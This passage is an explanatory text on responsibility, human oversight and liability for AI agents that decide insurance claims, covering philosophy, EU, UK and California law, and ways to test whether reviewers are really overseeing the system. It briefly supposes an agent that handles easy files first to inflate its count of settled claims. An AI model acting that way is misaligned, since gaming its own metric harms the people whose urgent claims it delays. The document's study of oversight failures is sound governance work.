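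The reply is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of error. Gong's condition about benefit also raises a difficulty when a volunteer sets up a fast AI agent for a charity and expects nothing in return. It isn't obvious that anyone then meets both conditions, although Gong holds that in theory someone always does. The rule is much easier to apply to a company that speeds up an agent to save money.

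**People can make themselves answerable.** The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that a person can make herself answerable for what an AI system does, which means that she owes an explanation to the people it harms. She can do this by saying so, before or after the harm, much as a person gives consent. He argues that she can't make herself blameworthy by promising in advance to take the blame. If she is at fault, others can blame her without the promise, and if she isn't, blame is out of place.

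According to this reply, the argument about blame is right, but someone can still be answerable when nobody is to blame. By signing, the manager can promise to find out what happened and explain it, which is modest but useful. The promise is worth little if she can't get the agent's records, and it is hardly voluntary if she would lose her job for refusing.

Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that people can be answerable without promising anything. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an explanation, because he caused the death and had a duty to guard against accidents. It would be callous to tell them the accident had nothing to do with him. If this is right, premise 1 is true of blame but not of answerability.

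Many philosophers disagree, since on a standard view people answer only for things that reflect their judgement, and this accident did not reflect the driver's. Kiener concedes that his argument isn't conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what people owe one another after such an accident. His argument seems especially useful for a rushed reviewer. If she tells a policyholder that she had 18 seconds to decide and approved the refusal, she has answered honestly, and the policyholder knows to ask next who set that limit.

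**Some gaps are acceptable.** The philosopher John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. The argument about gaps relies heavily on the assumption that they are. People sometimes face tragic choices, where every option does some wrong. They may pretend that there is a right answer, make somebody take responsibility, or delegate the choice. Danaher argues that delegating to a machine can spare people some of the moral and psychological burden.

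After a flood, the insurer might have hotel rooms for 40 of the 60 families that need one. If an agent allocates the rooms, no employee has to live with having turned away a particular family. But someone still has to decide whether the agent should favour families with children, families with someone ill or families far from relatives, and that person can answer for the rule. Danaher doesn't claim that every responsibility gap is welcome, and his argument doesn't excuse the insurer's errors in windscreen claims, which involve no tragic choice.

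The reply about speed is the most useful to the insurer, because the insurer can identify in advance who chooses how fast the agent works. Kiener's replies help when nobody was at fault but a policyholder deserves an explanation. None of these replies shows that someone will always deserve blame, and inventing a culprit to avoid a responsibility gap would be a mistake. Matthias himself describes a case where nobody is responsible and society bears the loss: a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

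### Meaningful human control

The debate on autonomous weapons also produced the demand for *meaningful human control*. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The *tracing* condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for what it does.

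Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. After a storm, the insurer may want to start with households that have lost their roofs. An agent that finds and pays those households first can meet the tracking condition while settling 1,000 claims an hour. It fails the condition if it starts with the easiest files because they raise its count of settled claims, even if the manager approves every payment.

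The insurer would fail the tracing condition if no one person understood the whole problem. Its engineer might know that the agent treats missing documents as a sign of fraud, and its claims manager might know that storm victims often lose their papers, without either knowing both facts. Either could become the person the condition requires by learning what the other knows.

Both conditions are hard to apply. An agent may act in line with the insurer's reasons in every test and then fail to do so in a situation nobody tested. People will also disagree about which reasons are relevant, since the insurer wants to limit its costs and the policyholder wants a fair hearing. The one person who understands the system may have no authority to change it, so the insurer also has to check that this person has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

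In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separated the responsibility gap into four:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their conduct to one another because an AI system did part of the reasoning. The claims manager can't tell a policyholder why his claim failed.
- In a *public accountability gap*, public officials can't explain a decision to citizens. This could happen if a benefits office used the insurer's agent.
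- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build or run a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Nobody at the insurer thinks that it is her job to look for faults in the agent.

If the insurer clearly explained every refusal, it would help close the gap in moral accountability, but the explanations would not show that anyone deserves blame for a wrong refusal. Assigning duties in advance mainly strengthens active responsibility, because someone then knows before the harm that she is supposed to prevent it. It can also narrow the culpability gap, since a person who neglects a duty she could have carried out may be at fault.

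### Blame for the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it.

The claims manager is at risk of this. If newspapers report that the insurer has refused hundreds of valid claims, the board can point to her signature, her login and her stop button. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

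Medsker and Virmani argue that systems sold as autonomous often depend on workers the public never hears about, such as data annotators and junior operators on short contracts, who correct the systems and can also face liability. The word "autonomous" can also remove blame from everyone. If the insurer announces that its autonomous agent made a mistake, it draws attention away from the people who chose the agent's goal, permissions and speed.

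Sometimes a person close to a failure deserves blame for it. A reviewer who had the full file, ten minutes to read it and no pressure, but approved a refusal without opening it, has done something wrong. To tell whether a reviewer is at fault or a scapegoat, the insurer can ask what she could have done differently that day, and what would have happened to her if she had. If catching the error would have meant missing her target and losing her bonus, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the target.

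Finding the person responsible can be just as hard when many people contributed. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

A wrongful refusal of emergency accommodation might result from four people's decisions. A product manager told the agent to reduce unnecessary payments. An engineer set the score above which a person reviews a refusal. The operations director doubled the speed before a holiday weekend, and a reviewer approved the refusal in 18 seconds. Each can say that the refusal would not have happened without the others.

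Kiener argues that this excuses none of them. In one of his examples, an engineer writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, and the owner fits tyres with less grip. In fog, the software and tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Both people are answerable for the whole crash, because answerability doesn't shrink as more people contribute. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to explain and be the right person to ask first. Someone whose safeguard would also have failed, but was never triggered, doesn't have to answer for the crash because she did not cause it.

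On this view, the trouble with AI is that too many people are answerable rather than too few. A policyholder who has to question a product manager, an engineer, a director and a reviewer may get only a partial explanation from each and still not be paid. The insurer therefore needs to tell policyholders in advance whom to ask.

Dividing the work deliberately also helps. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers must be explicitly assigned, trained and given a place in the organisation. They distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who watch results over time and redesign the system, and people who enforce rules and contracts. For example, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report while a developer looks for a gradual decline in accuracy. If the insurer appoints only reviewers, they may correct the same error hundreds of times without anyone asking why the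 agent keeps making it.

### Naming people for each class of decision

Naming one person to answer for all the agent's work is too crude, because that person can have plenty of time to review one kind of claim and none to review another. The insurer should first sort the decisions into classes by how fast they happen, how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it.

For each class, it then names the person who fills each of these roles:

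- setting the goal, including how to weigh a wrong payment against a wrong refusal;
- setting the speed;
- setting the escalation threshold, which determines what the agent must pass to a person;
- setting the stop rule, which determines when the agent must halt and who may restart it;
- reviewing decisions;
- arranging compensation when a decision was wrong.

The insurer might fill in the table as follows.

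| Duty | Payments for windscreens | Charges at the car-hire desk | Refusals | Subsidence claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claims manager | Claims manager | Board | Board |
| Speed | Operations director | Operations director, who decides whether to offer the service at all | Operations director, but the claims manager can slow the agent | Claims manager |
| Escalation threshold | Claims manager, using a risk score | None possible in half a second; the claims manager sets a spending ceiling | Board: a person sees every refusal | Board: a person decides every claim |
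| Stop rule | Finance director, using total payments | Finance director, using total charges | Claims manager, using the number of refusals | Claims manager |
| Review | Reviewers, on ten payments an hour | A reviewer, the next day | Reviewers, on every refusal | Claims manager with a structural engineer |
| Compensation | Complaints manager | Complaints manager | Complaints manager | Finance director |

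The insurer pays in every column. The last row lists who can approve the payment, so that a policyholder doesn't have to wait for the insurer to decide whose fault the error was.

A completed table proves little, because the insurer could write the claims manager's name in every cell. The insurer has to check that each named person has the authority and time to act, and the information to know when. These checks correspond to causal power and epistemic access. The insurer should also check whether the claims manager's targets give her a reason to neglect the duty.

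| Person and duty | What the check finds | What the insurer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims manager, who signs every letter | She has the authority to overrule the agent but time to read only ten files an hour | She signs the rules for each class, and letters state whether a person read the file |
| Operations director, who sets the speed | She has authority and time but never sees the error figures | She receives the results of the random checks every week |
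| Duty engineer, who halts the agent | He sees the alarm but has to reach the finance director first | He may halt the agent at once and explain afterwards |
| Reviewers, who check refusals | They have authority but see only the agent's summary | They see the whole file |
| Complaints manager, who arranges compensation | She has the information but can approve only £100 | She can approve the usual cost of a week's accommodation |

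The time check needs real numbers. If the agent refuses 8% of claims and each refusal takes three minutes to review, the five reviewers can read them all, add ten payments an hour and still keep the queue short. If each refusal takes six minutes, they can read only 50 an hour, so the agent has to slow to below 625 claims an hour, even if they review no payments.

The table lets the claims manager slow the agent because, if the operations director could raise the speed alone, she could make careful review impossible while the manager and the reviewers remained answerable for the reviews. Sterz and colleagues include the power to slow a system down among the features that help people oversee it. An insurer that doesn't want to give the manager this power could instead make the director answer for every refusal that goes out without a careful reading.

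The people who gain from a choice should also be partly answerable for it, as Gong's rule suggests. If the operations director earns a bonus for volume, the insurer shouldn't let her set the escalation threshold, because a looser threshold would raise her bonus and send more errors to policyholders. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. In their example, a manager has to hire the strongest candidates and also make sure the AI system that ranks them is fair.

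Assigning duties to named people has drawbacks. People may do only what their own duties require and ignore a fault that falls outside everyone's. A senior manager can push a risky duty down to a junior colleague, who then takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. To prevent this, the insurer can let people refuse a duty in writing if they lack the authority, time or information for it, and require the board to respond. It should also name a deputy for each duty, because the agent keeps working when the manager is on holiday.

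The insurer has to repeat the checks whenever it changes the agent, its speed or the number of reviewers. If nobody can pass them for some class of decision, the insurer can slow the agent, reduce the possible harm or leave those decisions to people. It may still accept a small risk that nobody can control, such as a £20 error at the car-hire desk, but only if it has said in advance who will pay. Sparrow's conclusion about weapons is more persuasive for refusals of emergency shelter, where compensation comes too late. By that reasoning, the insurer should not let the agent make such a decision if nobody is in a position to answer for it.

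## Meeting the legal duties of oversight and compensation

Once the insurer has decided who answers for what, it has to check the arrangement against laws that require a person to take part in decisions or watch the system that makes them, and against laws that determine who pays when a decision causes harm. An insurer that complies with the oversight laws can still owe compensation, because even a careful reviewer misses errors. If it breaks those laws but nobody suffers a loss, it may not owe damages.

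Several of these rules are new, and some don't apply yet.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions that no person takes part in | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, under different conditions | In force since 5 February 2026 |
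| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, opt-out and access | In force, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply |
| California's SB 1120 | Who may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 |
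| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive | Proof in negligence claims about AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| California's AB 316 | One defence in lawsuits about AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

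Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The extent of this last duty is unclear. A warning on the screen might satisfy a narrow reading, but in the experiments on training, telling people about automation bias reduced only some of their errors.

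Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

Competence and authority closely resemble epistemic access and causal power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Neither article mentions a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer. A deployer that gives its reviewers 18 seconds per file would find it hard to argue that they oversee the system effectively, but a regulator would have to rely on general wording to argue that they don't. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. For these systems, two competent people must separately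 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI embedded in products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. One reason was that the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were late, according to the official text in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The same law softened a duty that already applies to every developer and deployer. They had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

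Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to the insurer's agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not handling car and home insurance claims. The insurer's use of an agent to decide on emergency accommodation is therefore probably not high-risk, even though a refusal can seriously harm a family. If a public benefits office used a similar agent to decide who qualifies for housing support, that use probably would be high-risk.

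### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law applies more widely, because it depends on a decision's effect rather than a list of uses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

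The word "solely" leaves an easy loophole. An organisation can have a person adopt a machine's answer and claim that the person decided.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone who was then refused a loan. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information on which lenders based their own decisions. If that were right, the applicant could not have got a full explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

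The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

Under the ruling, if an insurer buys fraud scores from another company and its reviewers refuse nearly every claim with a bad score, the company that calculates the scores may be making automated decisions about policyholders it has never dealt with. But the court did not specify how much reliance is too much. The ruling covers scores that lenders almost always follow, and presumably not scores they treat as one factor among many. It is unclear whether it covers a score that a reviewer follows 80% of the time, particularly if the score is usually right.

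Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records a fine for breaching that article and the duty to inform people about the use of their data. The Dutch regulator found that Uber deactivated drivers' accounts without warning or human involvement between 2018 and 2022, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Some drivers lost access because Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud, such as needless detours to raise the fare, and others because of poor customer ratings.

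Uber says it will appeal. It says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also objects to the size of the fine, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for poor ratings in 2021. Courts often reduce or overturn such fines. The dispute is partly about whether a person reviewed particular decisions years ago, which is much easier to settle if the company kept a record of who reviewed each one.

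### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), after leaving the EU and has since replaced Article 22 in its own version. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, dates the change to 5 February 2026. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

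The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gave its interpretation in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks;
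- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

She should do this every time. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The ICO also expects a record of how she took part.

This test clearly separates the five ways of dividing the work between people and AI. A reviewer who decides with the agent's advice can pass it, and a reviewer who approves the agent's drafts can too, provided she considers each draft. Under a veto rule, the claims that take effect before she opens them are solely automated. The claims an agent settles without handing them over are also solely automated, even if someone audits them a month later.

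*Meaningful human involvement*, an ICO report on recruitment, describes a case very close to the insurer's. A hiring manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. One hiring process can therefore contain both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement.

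Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that many were letting the tools decide. The ICO often found that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers when there were many applications.

UK law now generally allows an organisation to make a significant decision solely by automation if it tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this intervention, which comes after the decision, from human involvement, which comes before it. An insurer, for example, can therefore either have someone properly consider each refusal or automate refusals openly and provide a good route of appeal. A quick click to approve a refusal doesn't count as human involvement, and an insurer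 that wrongly believes it does may never have set up the appeal.

The choice is narrower when the agent uses sensitive data. If a family's claim mentions a child's asthma and the agent takes this into account, the insurer needs the person's explicit consent to automate the decision. Without that consent, the insurer can automate the decision only if it is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law, and also meets a condition of substantial public interest.

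This interpretation could still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to finalise the guidance in summer 2026, and a statutory code that courts must take into account is not due before 2027. In October 2026, the regulator asked for evidence on AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that it suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, and warned that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The insurer's table of named duties would be a start on such a register.

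### Human involvement in California

California's privacy regulator has written a similar test into binding rules. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the business must tell people before using the technology on them, explain on request how the technology reached its result and, with exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

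These rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. An earlier draft also listed insurance, but the regulator removed it, so the rules probably don't cover an ordinary home insurance claim.

California law sets a stricter rule for health insurers. Under SB 1120, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

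SB 1120 specifies what the reviewer must consider, whereas many oversight rules require only that there be a reviewer. Nobody can consider a clinical history in 1.2 seconds, the average review time at issue in the Cigna litigation, which concerns events before the statute. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time, so two minutes per file might be enough to comply for a routine scan but not for a rare cancer.

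### Who has to pay

The rules on human involvement don't ensure that the AI's decisions are right. When a decision does harm, the injured person usually relies on contract law, negligence law or product liability. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took every care.

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Under the revised directive, 2024/2853, software, including AI, is a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside commercial activity. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, the effect of its ability to learn after release. The developer also remains liable for defects that arise later from updates under its control.

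Two provisions help people who could not otherwise prove how an AI system failed. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

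Under the directive, only individuals, not organisations, can claim compensation. They can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. They can't claim for purely financial loss, such as money that an insurer should have paid them.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and companies owe duties under the national laws that implement it, not under the directive itself. If a country misses the deadline for implementing it, people injured there will have to rely on the older law for the time being. The directive does not bind the UK, which still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which the status of software is uncertain.

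In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover other losses. It would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault, and in some cases courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's own law. This leaves a gap for people who lose money or a job through a wrong decision, whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't help.

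In lawsuits over harm from AI, California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. This removes the excuse that nobody at the company chose the outcome, and so addresses one form of the responsibility gap. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury found both Tesla and a driver partly at fault.

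### One refusal that a reviewer approved in 18 seconds

On a Friday night, a burst pipe floods a family's house, and they ask their insurer to pay for a hotel. The insurer's AI agent, bought from a developer, wrongly concludes that the policy has lapsed and drafts a refusal. A reviewer sees a one-line summary instead of the file and approves the refusal after 18 seconds. The parents can't afford a hotel, so the family spends the weekend in the damp house, and their son, who has asthma, ends up in hospital.

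**The reviewer** has the least to fear from these laws. The AI Act and the GDPR place their duties on organisations, so a regulator would normally fine the insurer, not her. If she was negligent, the insurer would generally have to pay for her mistake in both England and California, because she made it in the course of her work. Her employer could still discipline her. If she were a doctor refusing treatment in California, she might also have to explain her decision to her licensing board. The law protects her from liability more than it protects her reputation, which could suffer if the insurer lets people believe that she decided the claim.

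**The deployer**, here the insurer, owes the family the cost of the accommodation under the policy, whoever or whatever made the mistake. In England, it must pay valid claims within a reasonable time and can owe further damages if it doesn't. In California, an insurer that unreasonably refuses a claim can owe damages beyond the policy, and AB 316 bars it from using the agent's autonomy as a defense.

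The refusal was probably also a solely automated decision under the UK test. The reviewer had the authority to change it, but she did not consider the data behind it, and her employer had not shown her the file. If the decision was solely automated, the insurer needed to tell the family so and give them a way to reach a person who could reverse it. An appeals desk that opens on Monday would fit the wording of that duty better than its purpose. In the EU, the insurer would also have to show that an exception allowed it to automate the refusal, and it is debatable whether an insurance contract makes it *necessary* to refuse people automatically.

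Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. But the family would have to show that the breach caused the harm. The insurer might argue that a careful reviewer would have relied on the same faulty premium record and also refused the family. That argument would fail if the file contained a receipt for the latest premium.

**The developer** has no contract with the family. If the agent was defective and the new product liability rules apply, the parents could claim for their son's illness without proving that the developer was careless. They could not claim for a hotel bill. The reviewer's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes the child, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when a third party also contributed to the harm. The developer may then try to recover part of the money from the insurer.

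Several points in this claim are untested. The directive defines a defect as a lack of the *safety* people are entitled to expect, and a developer will argue that nobody expects claims software to protect a child's lungs. It may also argue that the agent only provided information, which isn't a product under the directive. The date matters too, because if the developer supplied the agent in the summer of 2026 and has updated it every week since, a court would have to decide whether any update changed it enough to make it a new product.

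It is also unsettled whether the developer made the decision in the sense of the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA calculated its scores for its own business and sold them to many lenders. A developer that pools data from many insurers and sells each of them a verdict looks more like SCHUFA than one that only supplies software for an insurer to run on its own data.

### The objection that oversight rules protect bad systems

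Some scholars think that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and finds evidence suggesting that people can't perform the required oversight. It also finds that the policies therefore make faulty or contested systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge. That person also shields the agency and the vendor from blame.

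Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show by experiment that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) objects that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what she is there to do. She might correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, give reasons, treat the people affected with dignity, slow the process down or take the blame. These roles need different skills and amounts of time. The paper warns that a badly designed combination can produce "the worst of both worlds", in which the person slows down a fast system that still leaves her no room for judgement.

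The criticism applies to some of the rules above more than others. SB 1120 gives the doctor a definite job, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person who intervenes a fairly clear one, which is to hear the affected person and reconsider. Article 14 of the AI Act is more open to the criticism because it relies on overseers to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a lot to expect of someone at a screen.

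The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator that oversees how EU institutions use personal data, has since accepted much of this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a technical paper that offers no legal interpretation, warns that oversight can become a symbolic gesture and give a false sense of security. It proposes a "presumption of automation" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the deployer treats the system as if it were deciding by itself. The EDPS also wants some systems banned, such as those that claim to read job applicants' emotions. It supports public evaluation and approval before some other systems go into use, much as Green does.

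Unlike Green, the EDPS is confident that oversight can work if organisations give reviewers enough time, training, information and authority. Some of its own examples give reason for doubt. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't. They tended to put their company's interests first, which training and time would not have changed.

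Still, Green's argument doesn't show that the law should stop requiring human involvement. The Uber drivers had a legal complaint because a rule required a person to take part. If an organisation can't meet such a rule just by naming a reviewer, the rule pressures it to improve the review or admit that the machine decides. This works only if a regulator can tell a real review from a nominal one.

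### Making compliance testable

An organisation can easily prove that it has a reviewer, a training course and an override button, but these don't show that the reviewer would notice a wrong decision. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, but no law discussed here sets any.

Organisations can start by checking their records of reviewers' decisions. In 2019, the ICO advised them to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions might count as solely automated (quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure, like any low override rate, is hard to interpret without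 knowing how often the system was wrong.

Logs can prove that a review was inadequate, for example by showing that the reviewer never opened the file, but they can't prove that a review was good.

A regulator could also test attention directly with planted errors, as the insurer already can. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) recommends checking whether users can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener at once whether she caught them.

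Suppose a regulator required reviewers to catch at least 80% of wrongful refusals. A reviewer who caught all 14 wrongful refusals planted in a test would pass, because a reviewer with a catch rate below 80% would do this less than 5% of the time (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044). If she missed one or two, she would need a longer test to pass. The result would hold only for errors like the planted ones, so someone other than the deployer should choose them.

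Another test would measure reliance, the deciding factor in the SCHUFA ruling. The insurer randomly splits its reviewers into two groups and gives both the same closed claims. One group sees a recommendation to refuse each claim, and the other sees a recommendation to pay it. If the first group refuses 90% of the claims and the second refuses 10%, the recommendation determines most of the outcomes. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the reviewers are mostly deciding for themselves. No court has adopted a threshold for such a test, and reviewers may behave differently if they realise that the claims aren't live. But the insurer would have a figure to give a regulator who asked about reliance.

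Some organisations will dislike these tests because a bad result is evidence against them. An insurer that learns its reviewers catch only 15% of wrongful refusals, and carries on, is in a worse legal position than one that never tested them. Regulators could reduce this incentive to stay ignorant by making the tests compulsory or by treating an untested review as no review. The EDPS's presumption of automation would come close to the second option if it became law. The insurer would then have to treat its refusals as automated until it could show that its reviewers change the wrong ones.

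## Dividing responsibility after a failure

The insurer will still wrongly refuse some claims, however well it tests its reviewers. When the family with the burst pipe complains, the insurer can quickly find out that its AI agent misread the policy and that a reviewer approved the refusal in 18 seconds. If it disciplines her before asking who set her pace and why her screen showed one line instead of the file, it may punish someone who could not have caught the error and leave the cause in place.

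### The order of an inquiry

The insurer should preserve the records before it asks anyone for an explanation. It needs the full file, a copy of what the reviewer saw, the times she opened and approved the draft, the length of her queue, and the history of the settings, including who last changed the speed. It also needs the version of the agent that wrote the draft, which the developer may already have replaced if it updates the agent every week.

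Someone whose own conduct is not in question should hold the copies of the records, because even an honest company can search its own records badly. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla said it had honestly but mistakenly thought a piece of evidence was not there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

The next step is to establish what each party could know and do, and when. For the family's claim, the inquiry might find this:

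| When | Who | What they could know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Developer's test team | The agent sometimes reads a late premium as a lapsed policy | Fix the fault or warn the insurer |
| Tuesday | Operations director | Doubling the agent's speed would cut review time from 36 seconds a file to 18 | Leave the speed alone or add reviewers |
| Friday, 6.02 p.m. | Reviewer | One line saying that the policy had lapsed | Approve or reject the draft, but not open the file |
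| Friday, 6.40 p.m. | Call handler | The parents had a receipt for the premium | Promise a call back on Monday |

The third column has to record what people could have known at the time. By Monday everyone knows the policy was valid, which makes the refusal look more obviously wrong than it did on Friday.

An inquiry has to identify who set the speed and the limits, even if those people weren't working when the refusal went out. If it looked only at Friday, it would find only the reviewer and the call handler, who had the least power to prevent the harm.

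The insurer should decide about blame, repair and compensation only after that, and separately. It can pay the family at once, whoever was at fault. Repair means changing whatever would let the same thing happen again. Repair depends on candid accounts, and the reviewer may be less candid about skimming files if the same interview could get her fired.

American accident investigators separate finding causes from assigning blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and recommends changes. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the agency doesn't assign fault or blame, and that US law bars people from using its reports as evidence when they sue for damages over an accident. Someone else still has to decide who is to blame, or a director who knowingly took an unreasonable risk would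 face nothing more than a review of lessons learned.

### Counting the changes before an action matters

People usually decide whether someone contributed to a harm by asking whether it would have happened without that person's action. This test fails when two actions were each enough to cause the harm.

Suppose the insurer sends out its refusals at seven o'clock, and each needs only one approval, either from a reviewer or from a timer that approves every draft at 6.55. On Friday the family's file had both approvals. The reviewer can point out that the refusal would have gone out without hers, and the operations director, who installed the timer, can say the same about the timer's, so by the usual test neither approval made a difference.

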